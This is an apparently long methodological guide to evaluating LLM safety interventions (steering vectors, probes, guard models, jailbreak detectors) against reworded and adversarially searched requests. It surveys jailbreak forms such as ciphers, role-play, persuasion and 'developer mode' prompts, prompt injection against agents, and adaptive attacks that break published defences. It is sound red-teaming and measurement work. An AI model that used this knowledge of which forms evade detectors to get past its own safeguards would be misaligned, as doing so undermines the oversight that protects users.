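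The chat template also belongs on the list. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled unsafe requests 7 to 30 points more often without the chat format's markers around the user's message, though Llama 3 models were unaffected. A team that changed the template between two runs could mistake its effect for an effect of wording.

Freezing the rewrites and the planned analysis before testing also helps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger registered their main hypothesis in advance and stored a hash of the rewrites, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When they later added two languages, they froze the new file too before testing any guard on it.

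Keeping the settings fixed shows whether a deployed safeguard still works on a new form, while choosing them again for each form shows whether a developer could build a better one. Le and Le tested both, using fixed vectors for the first and vectors extracted from rewritten questions for the second.

### Holding out forms as well as requests

A random split of the prompts puts every form, and often several rewrites of the same request, on both sides. The intervention can then do well on the test because it has met the style or the topic before. Suppose the block rates for harmful requests look like this (the figures are invented):

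| | Requests used in development | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forms used in development | 98% | 94% |
| New forms | 90% | 71% |

A team that held out only requests would report 94%, and one that held out only forms would report 90%. The relevant figure for an unfamiliar user is 71%, the result when both are held out. The other cells help diagnose the drop. The intervention works with a new topic or a new form, but much less well with both together, which suggests that it relies on familiar topics when the form is unfamiliar.

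The held-out forms should differ in kind from those used in development. If development included short stories, a test on film scripts is only slightly new. A safer design excludes at least one whole style, one whole format and one whole language from both development and threshold setting.

### Checking that rewrites keep their meaning

When a rewrite makes a harmful request harmless, an intervention that correctly allows it can appear to have failed. For example, an intervention might block 95 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording but only 75 after rewriting, an apparent loss of 20 points. If reviewers then find that 15 of the rewrites are no longer harmful, and that the intervention allowed all 15, it blocked 75 of the 85 requests that were still harmful, or 88%. The real loss is about 7 points.

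The same mistake can also make a defence look better than it is. In SORRY-Bench, the judge compares each answer with the original request, not the rewritten one. If the rewrite has lost the harmful part, even a fully helpful answer will not fulfil the original request, so it counts as a refusal.

Automatic word substitution is especially risky because it can change the meaning of the text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers rated on a seven-point scale whether they agreed that substitutions made by several attack programs preserved the meaning. They tended to disagree for every attack, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. Le and Le used similar programs, so some of the steering failures they count may also involve changes in meaning.

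*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) corrects for this by separating an attack's raw success rate from its "real" success rate, which counts only rewrites that people consider equivalent to the original. If an attack changes the verdict on 80% of items but people accept only 40% of those rewrites, its real success rate is 32%.

The wording of the question given to reviewers also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two texts are similar, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words are important. It recommends asking reviewers to rate whether the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and keeping a rewrite only if its average rating is at least 4.

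Language models can do much of the checking, but a model should not approve its own rewrites, since it may repeat its own misreading. Demirkiran and Ernstberger came close to this standard. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote most of their rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them, though Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the same developer as the writer. The human review gives more reason for confidence, since a person read all 580 rewrites in the original plan, rejected none and repaired one. Careful rewriting can evidently preserve meaning far better than word substitution does.

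When there are too many rewrites to read them all, reviewers should read every apparent failure, mixed with a random sample of apparent successes, without knowing which is which. Checking only the failures would remove mistakes that hurt the intervention's score and leave those that help it.

### Four cells and the difference in differences

A test needs block rates from four conditions: original and rewritten requests, each with and without the intervention. Let $B_1$ be the share of harmful requests blocked with the intervention and $B_0$ the share blocked without it. The change in the intervention's effect is

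$$\text{DiD} = \bigl(B_1^{\text{new}} - B_0^{\text{new}}\bigr) - \bigl(B_1^{\text{orig}} - B_0^{\text{orig}}\bigr)$$

This is called a difference in differences. Zero means the intervention adds as much protection in the new form as in the original, and a negative value means it adds less. Le and Le's main table omits $B_0^{\text{new}}$, and without it a reader cannot tell whether the rewording weakened the intervention or the underlying model.

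For a probe or guard, $B_0$ is the share of requests that the model refuses with the detector switched off, and $B_1$ is the share that the detector flags or the model refuses. A detector that flags only requests the model would have refused anyway has no effect by this measure.

The four rates are still needed alongside the estimate, because even the estimate's sign can depend on the scale. In Goyal and Daumé III's over-refusal tests, steering with a linear probe's weights lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety score by 0.20 more on wrapped requests than on plain ones. In log-odds, the drop was slightly smaller on wrapped requests, at about 1.3 compared with 1.6 on plain ones. The raw score scale is better for estimating how many more harmful answers users will receive, and log-odds are better for judging whether the steering vector acts differently on wrapped text.

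### Placebos, repeated runs and harmless counterparts

Verdicts can change because of random variation or trivial edits, and without controls for both, those changes will be wrongly attributed to the rewording. Running identical text several times measures the random variation. A placebo edit, such as adding a space, measures that variation plus any sensitivity to trivial edits. If the placebo changes 5% of verdicts and repeated runs change 1%, about 4 percentage points come from the edit itself, which is a weakness of the intervention. Repeated runs are still necessary when a model's sampling temperature is zero. gpt-oss-120b, the agent guard that an extra space affected most, ran at that setting.

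Each form also needs harmless requests. If every role-play in a test is harmful, a detector that flags all role-plays gets a perfect score. The harmless requests should use the same wrappers, languages and formats as the harmful ones, at similar lengths. Some should also cover the same topics, such as a role-play in which a hotel trainer asks which cleaning products not to mix. Then a low false-positive rate shows that the detector separates harmful from harmless requests within a form.

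### Testing the judge of outcomes

In tests of steering, a language model usually decides whether each answer is harmful. The form of a prompt tends to affect the form of the answer; a role-play prompt, for example, often gets a story. If the judge is sensitive to style, its errors will therefore vary with the form of the prompt, which is the variable being tested.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested safety judges by having a language model restyle answers that already had human labels. When the answers became stories, the share of harmful answers missed by each judge rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. A human annotator's labels for the restyled answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

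An error of that size can hide a failed intervention. Suppose 40% of answers are harmful in both forms, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in plain prose but 71% in stories, with 5% false positives in each. It will report harmful rates of 41% and 31%, so the intervention will seem to work better on role-plays. A sample of human labels in each form makes it possible to correct this. If $m$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the true rate is

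$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For the stories, (0.314 − 0.05)/(0.71 − 0.05) gives back 0.40. The correction needs separate values of $s$ and $f$ for each form.

The direction of a judge's bias is hard to predict. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every judge in *Know Thy Judge*. But Xie and colleagues noticed that bullet points could lead their own judge to mistake a harmless answer for one that fulfilled a harmful request. For example, it labelled a layout for a healthy-living website as fulfilling a request to promote eating disorders. A disclaimer at the end of an answer could make a harmful answer look like a refusal.

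That judge was good by ordinary standards. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand, half of them responses to rewritten requests, and compared judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Their fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 81%, slightly above GPT-4o at 79%, and searching for refusal phrases scored 37%. The annotators' agreement with one another averaged 90.5%.

A judge that scores well on ordinary answers may be less accurate when used to test an intervention. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and found that judges that do well on standard data can do worse when the attack or the model changes. Steering could cause a similar problem because it can make a model's answers repetitive or incoherent. The human-labelled sample should therefore include answers from the steered model.

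*Style Over Substance* recommends routinely restyling the answers without changing their content, scoring them again and reporting, beside the safety score, the share of verdicts that changed. In its experiments, adding one sentence changed 8% to 20% of verdicts for some judges. The judges had different weaknesses, so these do not cancel out when readers compare papers that use different judges. Judges were hardest to mislead when given the shortest instructions, which asked only about content.

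### Counting flips

Suppose each of $n$ requests has $k$ rewrites. Let $y_{i0}$ be the verdict on the original version of request $i$ and $y_{ij}$ the verdict on its rewrite $j$. The per-item flip rate averages the share of rewrites that change the verdict:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \ne y_{i0}]$$

The any-flip-per-set rate is the share of requests for which at least one rewrite changes the verdict:

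$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \ne y_{i0}]$$

Here is an invented test with six requests and five rewrites of each. An asterisk marks a flip.

| Request | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Question | Polite | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | Block | Block | Block | Allow\* | Block | Block |
| Harmful 2 | Block | Block | Block | Allow\* | Block | Block |
| Harmful 3 | Allow | Allow | Block\* | Allow | Allow | Allow |
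| Harmless 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block\* |
| Harmless 2 | Block | Allow\* | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Harmless 3 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Five of the 30 rewrites flip, so $F$ is 17%. Five of the six requests have at least one flip, so $A$ is 83%. A paper could truthfully report either figure, and a reader who did not check the definition would get a very different impression from each.

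As in the guard-model tests, the second rate also grows with the number of rewrites, because each rewrite is another chance for a random flip. A fair baseline for $A$ therefore needs five placebo runs.

The gap between the two rates depends on how the flips are spread across requests. The same is true of repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would first attend to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the person or animal first in 14% of its responses and GPT-5.6 Sol in 31%, but the shares of prompts on which they did so at least once in four attempts were nearly equal, at 36% and 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates were close because it usually made the same choice each time it saw a prompt.

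Neither flip rate shows whether the intervention got worse. That requires the changes in false negatives and false positives:

$$\Delta\text{FN} = \text{FN}^{\text{new}} - \text{FN}^{\text{orig}} \qquad \Delta\text{FP} = \text{FP}^{\text{new}} - \text{FP}^{\text{orig}}$$

In the table, the intervention misses one of three harmful originals (33%) and six of 15 harmful rewrites (40%), so the false negative rate rises by 7 percentage points. It blocks one of three harmless originals and five of 15 harmless rewrites, so the false positive rate does not change. Two of the five flips correct mistakes. But the intervention misses all three harmful requests when they are phrased as questions, a serious problem that the small average rise hides.

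### Paired and clustered intervals

Because every request appears in both forms, the analysis should compare the two results for each request. Suppose an intervention blocks 180 of 200 harmful requests in the original wording and 170 after rewording. If the analysis treats these as two separate samples, the 5-point drop in the block rate has a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 11.5, which includes zero. But if 12 requests went from blocked to allowed, 2 went from allowed to blocked and 186 stayed the same, the paired interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6, so the drop is probably real. The paired interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation from some requests being easier to block than others.

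Testing several rewrites of each request makes the confidence interval too narrow if the analysis treats every prompt as independent. Fifty requests with 20 rewrites each give 1,000 prompts, but an intervention that misses one rewrite of a request is more likely to miss the others. If outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 prompts contain about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 2.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

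A clustered bootstrap accounts for the similarity among rewrites of the same request. It draws 50 original requests at random, with replacement, and takes all 20 rewrites of each. The analyst repeats this a thousand times, recalculates the result each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each cluster should be the largest group of prompts that are variations on one another. Li and colleagues wrote 285 prompts, but many differed only in which animal they mentioned, so they clustered by the 34 underlying scenarios.

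Forms are a sample too, so to estimate performance on new wrappers, the bootstrap should resample the wrappers as well as the requests.

A test with no failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

An intervention with a failure rate just under 3% would get a perfect score on 100 prompts one time in twenty. For larger tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. These trials must be independent. If the 100 prompts are ten rewrites of each of ten requests, and rewrites of the same request always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials and the limit is 26%.

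### Why one average is not enough

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared jailbreak detectors on 28 hand-written attack types, most of which wrap, encode or otherwise transform a harmful request. Besides SmoothLLM, they tested a detector that flags high-perplexity prompts and GradSafe, which examines the gradients a prompt produces. The paper's own method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" and flags the prompt if the model's confidence in the start of its answer is low. The table shows AUC for Llama 2 7B on some of the attack types, followed by the averages for the paper's two groups.

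| Attack type | Perplexity | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-shift cipher | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.982 |
| Vowels removed | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| Request split into parts | 0.929 | 0.567 | 0.985 | 0.808 |
| Pretend developer mode | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Ban on refusal language | 0.007 | 0.555 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Several methods combined | 0.003 | 0.505 | 0.633 | 0.977 |
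| Average of 13 attacks that pit instructions against safety training | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.939 | 0.964 |
| Average of 15 attacks in forms that safety training covers poorly | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.878 | 0.955 |

The perplexity detector's performance varies widely between forms, which its average of 0.53 does not show. It is almost perfect on ciphers, but it ranks some fluent wrappers as less suspicious than nearly every harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues explain that well-written wrappers can be more predictable than ordinary questions. Reversing the detector's ranking would fix those cases but ruin its performance on ciphers.

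Even the separate figures may be too high, because the harmless prompts in this comparison were ordinary and had no wrappers. A harmless question written in the same cipher would look just as improbable as a harmful one, so an AUC of 0.999 may only show that the method detects ciphers. The same applies to the other three detectors. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so a report should also give the share of harmful prompts in each form that the detector catches at its frozen threshold.

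Results can depend as much on the model as on the form of the prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence in its first token without the added instruction. Against readable prompts from an automated attack, this method had an AUC of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.05 in Vicuna 13B.

### SORRY-Bench as a ready-made set

A team that cannot write thousands of rewrites can start with SORRY-Bench. It has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 kinds of rewrite in four groups. The last column shows the smallest and largest change in fulfilment that Xie and colleagues found across eight models.

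| Group | Variants | Change in fulfilment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing styles | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role-play, misspellings | −13 to +30 |
| Persuasion | Logical appeal, authority, misrepresentation, evidence, expert endorsement | 0 to +67 |
| Encodings | ASCII codes and Morse, Caesar and Atbash ciphers | −68 to +16 |
| Languages | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese, French | −58 to +60 |

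The groups make it easy to hold out whole forms. For example, a team could develop an intervention on questions, slang and French, then test it on role-play, misspellings, Tamil and all five kinds of persuasion. Persuasion is a demanding test because it raised fulfilment in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and technique. It also adds an argument to the request, so it is closer to a wrapper than to a paraphrase.

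All of the set's requests are unsafe, so the team must write harmless counterparts in every form. It must also add multiple-choice versions, because that format can suppress refusal. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion variants and Google Translate produced the translations, so the team should check that they keep the original meaning before using them. Some categories cover requests that many services would answer, such as help with drafting a lease. Blocking those may be a mistake, so the team should first drop the categories that its own policy allows.

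Xie and colleagues mostly sampled one answer per prompt, with some randomness. For a model that fulfils 30% of 440 requests, the standard error is about 2 points, so a published difference of 1 or 2 points between variants could easily be chance.

### Checklist

- Freeze the vector, layer, strength, threshold, template, rewrites and analysis before testing.
- Test new requests in forms that played no part in development.
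- Have people, and models that did not write the rewrites, check that the meaning survives.
- Measure original and rewritten requests with and without the intervention, and publish all four rates.
- Run placebos and repeats.
- Include harmless requests in every form.
- Compare the outcome judge with human labels in every form.
- Report both flip rates with their definitions, and the changes in false negatives and false positives.
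- Pair the comparisons and cluster the intervals by original request.
- Give results for each form and each model, with the number of independent requests behind them.

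## How to test against someone searching for a form that works

The block rates in the previous section are averages over a fixed set of rewrites. They are a poor guide to how soon someone who keeps trying new rewrites will find one that works, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

### Success over repeated tries

Suppose each new rewording of harmful request $i$ gets past the intervention with probability $p_i$, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is then $1-(1-p_i)^k$, the formula that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Over $n$ requests, the share with at least one success is

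$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]$$

The three invented interventions below all fail on 3% of single tries.

| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds on 3% of tries | 3% | 46% | 95% |
| 30% of requests succeed on 10% of tries, the rest never | 3% | 26% | 30% |
| 3% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 3% | 3% | 3% |

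No spread with the same average gives more successes than the top row or fewer than the bottom row, because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises. A one-try failure rate of 3% can therefore mean a failure rate anywhere from 3% to 95% after 100 tries.

Trying each request once does not distinguish these cases, because each intervention would fail on about 12 of 400 requests. With 20 tries per request, the failures in the top row would be spread over about 180 requests, while those in the bottom row would all fall on the same 12. A team therefore has to try each request many times and record the failures for each one.

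Real results tend to lie between the extremes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or file that an agent reads, against an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from 2024. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

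Some published comparisons set one attack's success rate over many tries against another's on a single try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe one that credited a new attack with 89% success, based on the best of 392 answers per request, and an older attack with 31%, based on a single answer. In their own test on Llama 2 7B, repeating each unmodified request 50 times with highly random sampling succeeded on 83% of requests. That figure is partly due to the request set, which included some harmless requests labeled "harmful", such as one for tips on using dating apps. Even so, any cleverer search should have to beat plain repetition.

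### Measuring and plotting the curve

If a team makes $M$ tries at a request and $c$ succeed, the chance that a random $k$ of those tries include a success is

$$\hat{S}(k) = 1 - \binom{M-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{M}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 20 tries, this gives 76% for $k = 10$. Putting the measured rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ instead gives 65%. This simpler method underestimates the success rate on average, and the error can be large. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 12 percentage points when using it to predict success after 1,000 tries from 100 measured ones.

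The most useful plot shows $S(k)$ against the number of tries on a logarithmic axis, with an interval clustered by request. A histogram of success rates per request should accompany it. If the curve flattens, the method either fails on the remaining requests or rarely succeeds on them. A request on which 100 tries all failed could still have a success rate of nearly 3%, so the solid line should end at the largest number of tries measured.

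*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) also measures the expected number of tries to the first success, which is $(M+1)/(c+1)$, or 7 in the example above. It reports the median over requests with at least one success. Leaving out the requests that never succeeded makes a defence look weaker than it is, unless the report also gives their number.

The tries must also differ from one another. A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same text the same score each time, so only a new wording counts as a new try. When a model samples its answers at random, resubmitting the same text can succeed by luck. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. The result should be close to 1.

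Both kinds of luck appear in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Hughes, Price and colleagues showed that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of small random variations of a prompt tried. When they resubmitted successful text prompts unchanged, only about 30% of the new answers were harmful. With sampling randomness set to zero, prompts tended either to keep working or to keep failing. A report should therefore state the number of wordings and the number of answers per wording separately. It should describe risk with the at-least-once rate, because a person who needs one answer doesn't need a reliable attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures that reliability by studying how often an attack succeeds on every try.

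Feng and colleagues predict an attack's success rate at 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per request. They assume that success rates per request follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to those 100 tries. This cut the average error from 12 points to 1.7. One-try rates can also mislead. In their results on GPT-4.1 mini, random variation did worse than a trained attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

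Under the beta assumption, the share of requests for which no try has succeeded falls as a fixed power of the number of tries. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent instead grows with the number of tries, so a fixed power fitted to a few tries will underestimate success over many. The results from Feng and colleagues fit this argument, since 9 of their 12 predictions were too low and 2 were too high, though most of the errors were small. Biroli's evidence comes from models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly from adding random noise to the prompt's internal representation, which is quite different from a person rewording a request.

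Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 100 tries even if none do. Reviewers should therefore read the answers the judge labeled harmful before anyone plots the curve.

### Static tests and two kinds of search

The number of tries matters less than whether the person making them learns from the results.

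- In a static test, the team fixes the inputs, or the random process that generates them, in advance.
- In a search with feedback, each outcome influences the next input, but the method is a general one that takes no account of how the defence works.
- In an adaptive search, the people or programs searching know the defence and change their method to defeat it.

Trying random variations is a static test, even with 10,000 tries, because no try uses the results of earlier ones. Biroli says the model does not describe attacks that build on earlier results, so a curve fitted to random tries does not bound what a search with feedback could find.

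A successful attack in any of these tests proves that a working form exists, but what a team can conclude from finding none depends on the test. After a static test, it can conclude that the defence handles inputs like those tried. After a search with feedback, it can conclude that a general method with that access and budget found nothing. A failed adaptive search gives the best available evidence of robustness, but only against the effort spent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that no such test can prove a defence robust.

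Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive searches against 12 published defences, including prompts, fine-tuned models and separate detectors. The searches succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Circuit breakers failed on every HarmBench request, though they had held harmful answers to a few percent in several static tests. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence and scenario covered. On a subset attempted by both automated search and the human participants, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

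Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, so most of these results do not concern users who reword their own requests. The automated search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a service would normally hide. But it did not always need these scores or information about the defence to succeed. Against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information.

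Other tests have found similar gaps. In CAISI's evaluation, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and one developed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined a detector that reads two directions in a model's activations and had let through 0% of attacks in some settings. Adaptive attacks against it on Llama 3 8B succeeded 46% of the time on average. The paper's replacement, which checks several layers and token positions, held the best adaptive attack to 7% at 13 times the compute. That is promising, but the same people designed the replacement and the attack on it, so an independent team might find a stronger attack.

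Some newer defences restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise bad text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most of the main results for these defences come from static tests, and that no standard, independent adaptive test exists for them. There is no evidence yet that they would fail in the same way.

### Does unlimited search make every defence fail?

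Results like these could suggest that testing is futile, because language offers so many ways to ask for something that a long enough search will get past any defence. Nasr and colleagues come fairly close to this view. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day.

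Someone who keeps searching will probably find a form that gets past current defences. Dziemian (2026), writing for the red-teaming company Gray Swan, describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. But a defence that someone can eventually break may still stop most people who try, depending on how much effort the search takes.

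Suppose a service suspends an account after five blocked tries. If each try has a 3% chance of success, an account has a 14% chance of succeeding before suspension, so an attacker needs about seven accounts on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 200. Both defences fail against unlimited search, but 200 accounts are much harder to get than seven when each requires proof of identity.

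Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to measure this effort. Testers try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many each tester has obtained against hours spent. The testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their totals whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team tries to get around the bans to estimate how much time to add. The developer then compares the curve with estimates of how long people would persist. Those estimates rest partly on expert judgement, and the developer in the paper is hypothetical, but a company could act on the number the method produces.

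The effort needed to break a system varies a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, though the institute still found vulnerabilities.

Relying on the difficulty of the search has serious weaknesses, however. Once one person finds a working form, others can copy it with almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having the developer buy working attacks and update its safeguards daily. Account limits also don't stop someone who has a copy of the model and its detector and can search in private. This is a particular problem for steering vectors and probes on openly released models.

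Account limits can hurt harmless users too. Suppose someone sends 1,000 harmless prompts a year, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and five flags in a year lead to suspension. About 3,700 in a million such users would reach five flags by chance alone. In practice the flags would cluster on people such as nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

On balance, the objection refutes the claim that a defence is unbreakable, but not the claim that it makes misuse take more time or resources, or makes it easier to notice. Google DeepMind deployed its Gemini probes even though they did little against adaptive attacks, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that such work can supplement measures aimed at users.

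### What a report should state

If a defence's value lies in the effort needed to break it, an attack's success rate means very little without the attack budget. Yet *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies evaluated attacks by success rate alone. The table gives an invented example of adequate reporting.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Testers saw answers and refusals but no scores, and had read a full description of the probe |
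| Tries | 500 for each of 120 requests |
| Compute and labour | 40 hours on one graphics processor and 300 hours of paid testing |
| Stopping rule | Testers made all 500 tries even after a success |
| Meaning check | Reviewers read all 41 successful inputs and rejected 9 that no longer asked for anything harmful |
| Usefulness | The median harmful answer was 30% as useful as the unguarded model's |
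| False positives | The probe flagged 0.4% of ordinary traffic at the threshold used in the search |

A searcher's access includes what they can see as well as what they know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to the model's internals, access to output scores, and access to generated text alone. Le and Le's search against steering vectors used the probability of the target answer, which an ordinary user of a chat service would not see.

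The rule for when to stop trying can badly distort the measured success rate. Suppose testers stop at the first success on each request and record one success divided by the number of tries. If the true rate is 3% for every request, these figures will average about 11%, because a success on the first try counts as 100%. Testers can avoid this by making a fixed number of tries on each request or by analyzing the results with a method designed for early stopping.

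Counting tries also requires a rule for which ones to include. For its vulnerability rates, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Including queries from people who were barely attacking would make the system look safer. The paper also reports the average number of hours to find a serious vulnerability, which is easier to relate to a real person's effort.

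Testers need to measure the usefulness of answers separately from whether requests get past the guard, because disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Clymer and colleagues grade answers from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers must also measure the false-positive rate at the same detector threshold they use in the search. Otherwise a developer could tighten the detector for the test and loosen it for customers.

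### Matching the test to the claim

Some interventions don't need an adaptive search. A developer who steers a model to refuse fewer harmless questions may want to claim only that the benefit survives ordinary rewording, which doesn't require testing against a determined attacker. The same developer would need much more evidence to claim that the steered model still resists misuse.

| Claim | Minimum test |
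|---|---|
| It works on everyday rewording | New requests in held-out forms, with harmless requests in the same forms |
| It works when people rephrase after a refusal | The same, with at least 20 different tries per request and a curve |
| It resists familiar attacks | Held-out types of attack, with results for each type |
| It resists casual misuse | A search with feedback that sees only answers and refusals, within a stated budget |
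| It resists deliberate misuse | Adaptive searches by programs and skilled people who know the defence, with useful answers and the cost of bans taken into account |

The second row usually gets less attention than it deserves. Many people who rephrase a refused request are asking for something harmless that the system misunderstood. The same curve for harmless requests shows how many tries they need before the model helps.

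Even a good result against deliberate misuse goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* predicts that new methods of evasion will appear after release and that more people will try them. It describes continued testing or rewards for reported attacks as ways to keep the estimate current. A claim that an intervention withstands deliberate misuse should therefore give the date and budget of the last search.
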